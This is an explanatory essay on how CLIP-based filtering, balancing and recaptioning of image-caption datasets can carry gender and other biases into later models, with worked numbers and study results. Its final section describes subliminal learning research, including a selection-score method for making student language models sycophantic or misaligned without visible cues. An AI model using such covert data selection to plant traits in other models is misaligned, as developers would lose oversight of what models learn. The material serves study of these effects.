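No published experiment appears to have varied only the match-score filter and measured how the resulting models judge or depict people. In OpenAI's test of GLIDE, a model trained on filtered data produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". That test had the right design, but its filters targeted sex and violence. Sarridis and colleagues compared seven sets of models that differed only in their training data, and found that models trained on curated data tended to do better. Their measure involving people was accuracy on hair colour, which is only loosely related to whether a model treats people as criminals or executives.

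Researchers could run a first version of the missing experiment within days by applying the association tests and the crime-label test to the three pairs of public models that Massiceti and colleagues used. In each pair, one model was trained with a CLIP filter and the other without. The researchers would need several sets of labels because the results are so sensitive to wording, and they should report results for race and gender separately from those for flowers and insects. Testing portrayal would take more work because someone would have to train two image generators.

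The result could go either way, since a filter that favours stereotypes may also remove many insulting captions.

### Balancing the data

Builders can also try to correct the data directly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, trained over 150 models to test a method for balancing training data. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and a target share. If men appear in 80% of the pictures and the target is 50%, it is 30 points. Association bias is a difference in how often something, such as a job, appears with one group compared with another:

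association bias = | P(job | men) − P(job | women) |

The method gives every pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 if a picture shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if the pair involves a given job, and let π be the target share of women. The method looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0 and average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

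The first condition sets the share of women in the whole dataset, and the second sets their share among pairs that involve the job. If a dataset had 80 male and 20 female engineers and the target was half women, the method could keep all the women and a quarter of the men. The method removed only about 10% of the pairs when applied to Google's web data.

Balancing worked well against representation bias. On pictures that gave no evidence of gender, models trained on balanced data favored the word "man" over "woman" less strongly. Using balanced data for just the last 10% of training had a large effect, so a developer could use balancing on an existing model. Association bias was harder to reduce. It fell gradually as more of the training used balanced data, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing from the start.

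They also tried to remove the links between gender and things related to jobs, such as computers and briefcases, in case a model learned to associate gender with jobs through them. This reduced representation bias further but made the method worse at reducing association bias, probably because the extra conditions competed with the original ones.

One of their experiments used data from which they had already removed pairs with low match scores. They showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. If it chose the woman for "nurse" 69% of the time and the man 31% of the time, the skew was 38 points. The table shows the skew for the most skewed job:

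| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Most of the skew remained. Balancing did not reduce the quality of this model, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the earlier experiments, with little filtering, balancing had improved classification but made models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the better data and a newer type of model for avoiding that decline. They changed both at once, along with the training length and the measure of association bias, so their results don't show whether match-score filtering had reduced or increased the original skew.

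Balancing also requires a label for every characteristic a builder wants to balance, and this study covered only perceived gender and occupation. Balancing should come after filtering, because a filter that passes men's pictures more often will unbalance a pool that was already balanced.

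## When one model selects or writes the captions for the next

Premise 6 is that the effect compounds when each model selects data for the next. Whether it does depends largely on what each new filter model can choose from. A small skew grows with every round if the model can choose only from pairs the last filter kept, but may stay the same size if the model goes back to the raw pool. Experiments with repeated filtering have measured accuracy on standard tests, so they give little direct evidence about groups of people.

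### How a loop could compound

One concern is a feedback loop in which developers use CLIP to select training pairs from the web, train a successor on those pairs, and then use the successor as the next filter. If the successor's training data has few pictures of some group, it may match such pictures with captions less well and give them lower scores, leaving even fewer for the model after it.

Suppose a pool contains a million pictures of people, 587,000 of men and 413,000 of women, which is about the ratio that Hong and colleagues found among CommonPool's faces. Their audit implies that the CLIP filter passed about 28.6% of the men's pictures and 24.8% of the women's. If every later filter had the same pass rates and worked only on the previous filter's output, the numbers would develop like this:

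| Round | Men | Women | Men per woman | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 587,000 | 413,000 | 1.42 | 41.3% |
| 1 | 167,882 | 102,424 | 1.64 | 37.9% |
| 2 | 48,014 | 25,401 | 1.89 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 13,732 | 6,299 | 2.18 | 31.4% |
| 4 | 3,927 | 1,562 | 2.51 | 28.5% |

For two groups A and B with fixed pass rates,

ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × (p_A / p_B)ⁿ

This kind of filtering also discards most of the data. Only about 0.5% of the pictures remain after four rounds. A builder who started with CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs and kept 30% in each round would have about 104 million left after four, far fewer than CLIP itself was trained on. Each filter would also have to be different from the last or stricter, because applying the same model with the same threshold again removes nothing.

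If each filter goes back to the raw pool instead, the ratio is 1.42 × 1.153, or 1.64, after every round. It grows only if the filters themselves become more skewed. Let dₙ be the factor by which the filter in round n multiplies the raw ratio, and let k stand for how strongly a skew in one model's training data carries over into its pass rates when it becomes the next filter. A simple model of this is

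dₙ₊₁ = d₁ × (dₙ)ᵏ

If k is 0, the factor stays at 1.153. If k is 0.5, it approaches 1.153², or 1.33, and the ratio of men to women levels off at about 1.89. The skew grows without limit only if k is 1 or more. Nobody appears to have measured k for any group of people.

### Four models in a row

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (June 2026) reports the closest experiment to this loop. The researchers trained a CLIP-type model on the 11.5 million pairs they could still download from DataComp's smallest pool. They used that model to score the whole pool, then trained a second model from scratch on the top 30%. The second model scored the whole pool again to select training data for a third, and the third did the same for a fourth.

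| Model | Filter | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 13.5 |
| Second | First model | 14.6 |
| Third | Second model | 15.4 |
| Fourth | Third model | 15.6 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 |
| One model, trained four times as long | None | 18.4 |

Each model did better than the one before, but the gains shrank from 1.1 points to 0.8 and then to 0.2, the last of which is within the variation between training runs. Using the whole training budget to train a single model on unfiltered data worked better than any of the filters.

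So repetition did not make the models worse on these tests, but it could still have made some groups rarer. An average over 38 tests can rise while that happens, and the study reports no results on groups of people. Replacing CLIP also did not guarantee a neutral filter, because the first model learned from the raw pool, where men were already more common than women, and English captions were more common than captions in any other language.

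The study's longer experiments, which trained on eight times as many examples, tested whether to discard the low-scoring pairs at all. Training only on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP selected gave an average score of 17.3, training on all the data gave 19.0, and training on a mixture of the two gave 19.6. The difference between 19.0 and 19.6 is smaller than the variation between runs (about 1.1 points), but the mixture's advantage was clearer on ImageNet, where it scored 9.8% against 9.0% for all the data.

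The mixture adds a second copy of the selected 30% to the full pool. In the longer training, using only the selected pairs repeated each one about 30 times, which probably left the model little more to learn from them. The mixture repeated each selected pair about 14 times and every other pair about 7 times. It therefore gave more weight to the pairs that probably had good captions, without losing the rest. Keeping the rest matters because a filter model can't easily tell a bad caption from a good one that it hasn't yet learned to understand.

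DataComp's main experiments favoured filtering because each model trained on only as many examples as the pool contained. When models train for eight times as long, running out of new examples becomes the bigger problem.

Mixing should also weaken a filter's skew. A group with pass rate p has a weight of 1 + p in the mixture, instead of p. With the pass rates above, the ratio of men to women would rise by a factor of 1.286 / 1.248, or about 1.03, compared with 1.153 for the filtered pairs alone. Even a group whose pictures all failed the filter would keep half the weight of a group whose pictures all passed. This calculation covers only how often each picture appears in training, and the study did not test what the models learned about the people pictured.

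Self-Filtering, the method the researchers recommend, uses the same mixture but trains one model continuously. The model periodically rescores the full pool and updates the selection, so a pair it rejects early can return later. A new model trained on the final mixture averaged 19.7, about the same as one trained on the mixture based on OpenAI's CLIP.

### Why a better model can be a worse filter

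The loop also depends on builders wanting to use their newest model as the next filter. Fang and colleagues considered using models this way in their work on data filtering networks, which are models built to select training data. They used CLIP-type models from various sources, including some trained on LAION and DataComp data, to filter the same pool of 128 million pairs. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the accuracy of models trained on the data it selected. One model was about 30% less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP and filtered just as well.

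The quality of the filter model's training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from CC12M, a relatively clean public dataset, and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from the web. The models' own accuracy fell steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped sharply as soon as a small part of the data was unfiltered. A model can evidently learn to recognise objects from noisy captions while also learning to accept such captions.

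This finding seems to conflict with the four-model experiment, in which better models selected better data. However, those four models learned from the same pool, while Fang and colleagues compared models trained on very different data. Accuracy may be a fair guide to filtering ability only among models trained on similar data.

Fang and colleagues started their best filter from OpenAI's CLIP weights and trained it on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked. They then trained it on ImageNet and on two collections of photographs with human descriptions, MS-COCO and Flickr30k. This training replaced much of what CLIP had learned from the web with people's decisions about what counts as a good caption, though the filter may have kept some of CLIP's associations. A filter trained from scratch on 135 million of the checked pairs, then on ImageNet, worked almost as well. The model trained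 on the pairs it selected reached 80.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.4% for the best filter.

The checked pairs are private, so outsiders can't examine whose pictures they contain. Fang and colleagues also built a filter from public data, and it did better than OpenAI's CLIP (30.7% against 28.5% on ImageNet, with the 128-million-pair pool). About half of the public-data filter's training pairs came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. CLIP already favours stock photographs, and a filter trained on their captions might favour them even more.

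### Learning to select from a test

A builder who cares about test results could train the filter on them directly. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, did this with two models, a scoring model that judges pairs and a reference model that learns from them. Each training step has four parts:

1. The scoring model scores a batch of web pairs, and the software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
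2. The reference model learns from the batch, with heavily weighted pairs counting for more.
3. The updated reference model classifies pictures from ImageNet's training set.
4. The scoring model's parameters change in the direction that would have reduced the reference model's errors.

A pair therefore gets a high weight if learning from it helps a model with ImageNet, whether or not its caption is especially accurate. Used alone, this method gave 31.6% on ImageNet, slightly above the 30.5% from DataComp's best original method at the same scale. Shechter and Carmon then learned a weighted combination of 12 scores, including this one and the ordinary match scores of two CLIP models. The combination reached 40.1% with a new way of sampling from the results. It gave the two CLIP match scores weights of only 0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.65 for the new method's score and 0.80 for a reproduction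 of Fang and colleagues' filter.

CLIP still had a large influence, because the scoring model used the vectors of an OpenAI CLIP model that Shechter and Carmon kept unchanged. When they let training alter that model too, accuracy fell to 13.5%. Replacing the original CLIP model with one trained on DataComp-1B raised accuracy from 31.6% to 32.5%. This replacement is a small real example of the loop in premise 6. OpenAI's CLIP helped select DataComp-1B, a second model was trained on that dataset, and the second model then helped select pairs for a third. The results show a benefit on ImageNet but not whose pictures gained or lost.

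A builder could in principle make such a filter fairer by using tests on objects from around the world. Shechter and Carmon used the training sets of 22 tasks, including Dollar Street's household objects, and got almost the same results as with ImageNet alone, but ImageNet supplied most of the examples. When they weighted the 22 tasks equally, ImageNet accuracy fell to 27.4% and the average over all tests also fell, perhaps because the smallest tasks had only about a thousand examples and the scoring model's training repeated them too often.

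They also found that selecting too narrowly can lower the later model's average score. Their sampling method repeats high-scoring pairs, up to 56 times in the best dataset for ImageNet, and a penalty limits the repetition. With 25.7 million different pairs, the later model scored 40.1% on ImageNet and 37.5% on average. A stronger penalty, which allowed 29.4 million different pairs, lowered the ImageNet score to 39.5% but raised the average to 37.8%, so choosing by ImageNet score alone would favor the less varied dataset.

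### Balancing captions without a filter model

Meta's MetaCLIP does not use match scores at all. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to reconstruct how OpenAI had selected CLIP's own training pairs. They rebuilt OpenAI's list of 500,000 search terms from English Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. A caption must contain at least one of these entries, which about half of English captions do. The method then limits how many pairs the common entries can contribute. For an entry that occurs in n captions, the chance that it selects any one of them is

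P(selected) = min(1, t / n)

where t is 20,000. If any entry in a caption selects the pair, the pair stays. "Photo" occurs in 54 million captions, so it selects only about one in 2,700 of them, while an entry that occurs in 15,000 captions selects them all.

The limit matters because about 3% of the entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches in the pool of 1.6 billion pairs, while 114,000 entries had no match. With the same model size and number of training steps, models trained on 400 million matched pairs reached 60.8% accuracy on ImageNet without balancing and 65.5% with it. A larger model trained on the balanced data reached 76.2%, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP and 72.7% for a model trained on LAION-400M.

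Balancing also made captions fit their pictures better, although the method never compares them. People rated the fit of 100 balanced and 100 unbalanced pairs from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.41 for the balanced pairs and 3.72 for the unbalanced ones. Captions with uncommon words are probably more likely to describe something specific. But the travel agency's "Cheap flights to Marrakesh, Morocco holidays" would still have a good chance of being kept, because it names a city and a country.

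On DataComp's pool, Xu and colleagues' method gave 76.7% with the larger model, about the same as the 76.4% that Gadre and colleagues got by keeping the top 30% of match scores. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training settings, but it suggests that a builder can get much of the benefit of a CLIP filter without using one. Fang and colleagues' specialised filter still did better.

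MetaCLIP has an advantage for rare subjects. If "guide cane" is on the list and has fewer than 20,000 matches, every matching pair stays, even if CLIP would not recognise the object. The list has gaps, however, because it depends on what Wikipedia's editors wrote about and what people looked up. Xu and colleagues still used software to detect unsafe pictures and identify English captions, and those tools can be skewed. MetaCLIP's data had the lowest bias coefficient in the association tests, though not by a clear margin.

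*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the restriction to English. It used separate lists for each language, drawn from Wikipedia in 329 languages and WordNet in 31, and gave each language its own limit. A single limit set for English would be far too high for a language with few captions, and that language's most common words would crowd out the rest. In a small test, separate limits raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%.

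| Training data | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Landmarks | Household objects (Dollar Street) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |

With the same amount of training, worldwide data improved landmark recognition by 13 points but lowered the ImageNet score by about one point. More than doubling the training eliminated the ImageNet drop for a large model, but a smaller one still did slightly worse than its English-only counterpart. Neither dataset had been filtered by match score, so the comparison measures the value of other languages rather than the harm done by CLIP filtering.

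All of these methods replace CLIP's judgement with another one:

| Method | What decides which pairs a model learns from | Main source of that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Filtering | The match scores of the model in training | Common patterns in the raw pool |
| Data filtering networks | The match scores of a specialised model | People who checked captions, plus standard image collections |
| Filter Like You Test | Usefulness for a test | ImageNet, seen through CLIP's vectors |
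| MetaCLIP | A list of words with limits | English Wikipedia and WordNet |
| MetaCLIP 2 | Separate lists for each language | Wikipedia and WordNet in many languages |

### From selecting captions to writing them

A builder can also keep a picture with a poor caption and have a model write a new one. In BLIP, which Salesforce researchers released in 2022, one part of the system writes a caption for each web image, and another compares both the scraped caption and the new one with the image and discards any that don't fit. The filter rejected 25% of the generated captions when the two parts had separate parameters but only 8% when they shared them, which suggests that sharing parameters made the filter miss more of the poor captions.

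*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) tested generated captions on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. The best mixture of scraped and generated captions beat DataComp's best filter by 2 points on ImageNet and 4 points on average. The generated captions were less varied as a group than the scraped ones, which is one reason to keep both. The models that scored best on standard captioning tests did not reliably write the most useful training captions, and Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern for filters.

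A model that rewrites captions can drop names and local terms. It would probably describe the newspaper's photograph as "a woman holding a bowl at a market stall", which fits the picture but leaves out Fatima Alaoui's name. It might also replace *kiji* with "bird". Meta's *Meta CLIP 1.2* (2024) offers a way to avoid this by training a model to edit the existing alt text instead of writing a new caption. The training examples were edits that human annotators made over several rounds to make alt texts fit their images.

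Rewriting captions can't bring back pictures that a filter has already removed. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) used a model to write new captions for about 1.3 billion images from DataComp-1B. Models trained on the new captions matched pictures with text better, and image generators followed complicated requests more closely. But a CLIP filter had helped select those images based on their old captions. As with translation, dataset builders who want to keep pictures that the filter would otherwise discard have to rewrite the captions before filtering.

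Rewriting captions also lets builders decide how a dataset describes people. In 2025 Mozilla used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove demographic words from caption data. A model trained on the result should be less likely to guess a person's race or gender. But the pictures don't change, so if most of those captioned "a doctor" show men, a model can still learn to associate the word with men. With the demographic words gone, auditors who search the captions for "woman" will find less evidence of the imbalance.

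### AI-written alt text returns to the web

Website software that drafts alt text with AI can create a loop that no dataset builder intended. A shopkeeper uploads a photograph and accepts the description the software suggests. A crawler later collects that description as a scraped caption, with nothing to show that a model wrote it. Because CLIP tends to give higher scores to literal descriptions, the pair is probably more likely to pass a match-score filter than if the shopkeeper had written "free delivery" instead.

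This would be an improvement for many pictures, since a simple description would make them eligible for datasets that skip images without alt text. The photographs are also still real, so this loop should be less damaging than one in which models learn from generated pictures.

The greater risk is that the captioning model and the filter fail to recognise the same things. Many captioning systems contain a CLIP-type model. If such a system doesn't recognise a guide cane, it may write "a person with a walking stick", and a CLIP filter may give that caption a high score for the same reason. A later model would then learn the wrong name from a pair that seemed correct. BLIP's lenient filter suggests that this could happen, but nobody appears to have measured how often it does on the web. The large surveys of alt text don't establish how much of it AI now writes.

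### Passing on a preference by selection alone

Research on language models suggests that a selection of training examples can convey more than anyone could see in the individual examples. This research grew out of work on subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the usual experiment, in which researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it write number sequences. A student trained on those numbers often starts naming the cat as its favourite animal. But the teacher in that experiment writes the data, while a filter model only chooses among existing image-caption pairs.

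Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a method that works purely by choosing, called logit-linear selection. It starts from an existing dataset in which each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The teacher calculates how likely each response is, once with an instruction s such as "You really love owls" and once without it. Each example then gets the score

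w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the teacher normally assigns the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one, and three times the probability when instructed to love owls. Then w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the highest-scoring examples and trains the student to favour the preferred response in each. The student is trained without the instruction, and the teacher writes none of the text.

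*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with four existing datasets and a small open model as both teacher and student. Students could acquire the preference for owls, depending on how they were trained. On one dataset, keeping the student closer to its original behaviour strengthened the effect, and loosening that constraint almost removed it.

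The method also works for traits that matter more than a favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 examples from 740,000 to make students either sycophantic (too eager to agree with users) or misaligned (behaving in ways their developers don't want). Every student tested showed more of the chosen trait than both the original model and a model trained on a random subset. Some students were different models from the teacher, so the effect did not depend on a shared starting point.

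Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of parameters added to a model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect with number sequences to LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that the effect can also occur without LoRA if the dataset is large enough. With 25,800 number sequences, a student whose parameters could all change named the cat only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the most restricted LoRA student. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly.

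These results make it more plausible that a filter could pass on an association even if every caption it kept was accurate and harmless. A CLIP filter might slightly prefer pictures of men for "doctor" and pictures of women for "nurse", and millions of these small preferences could add up. MIT lecture notes similarly attribute the effect of logit-linear selection to many weak correlations adding together.

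But ordinary caption filtering probably has a weaker effect. Logit-linear selection ranks examples only by how well they fit the unwanted trait, and the sycophancy experiment kept about 3% of them. A match score mostly reflects how well a caption fits its picture and only slightly reflects the skew, and DataComp's filter kept 30%. The language-model students had also finished their general training, and under the interpretation in the MIT notes, the effect strengthens tendencies a model already has. A CLIP-type model usually starts untrained and learns its associations from the filtered data.

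Generated captions call for more caution because the earlier model writes the data. In a related experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. The researchers used software to remove every answer with even a subtle detectable sign of the preference, but student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. Later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and human readers could often spot them. Deleting demographic words from captions may similarly leave other wording that reflects the captioning model's assumptions.

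Nobody appears to have tried this kind of selection on image-text data. Researchers could take two versions of a filter model, one trained to associate men with "doctor", and score every pair in a raw pool with both. Training a new model on the pairs whose two scores differ most would show whether selection alone can pass on a gender association. Researchers could then use each version as an ordinary filter and compare the results, to see how much of the effect remains when the filter is mainly removing bad captions.
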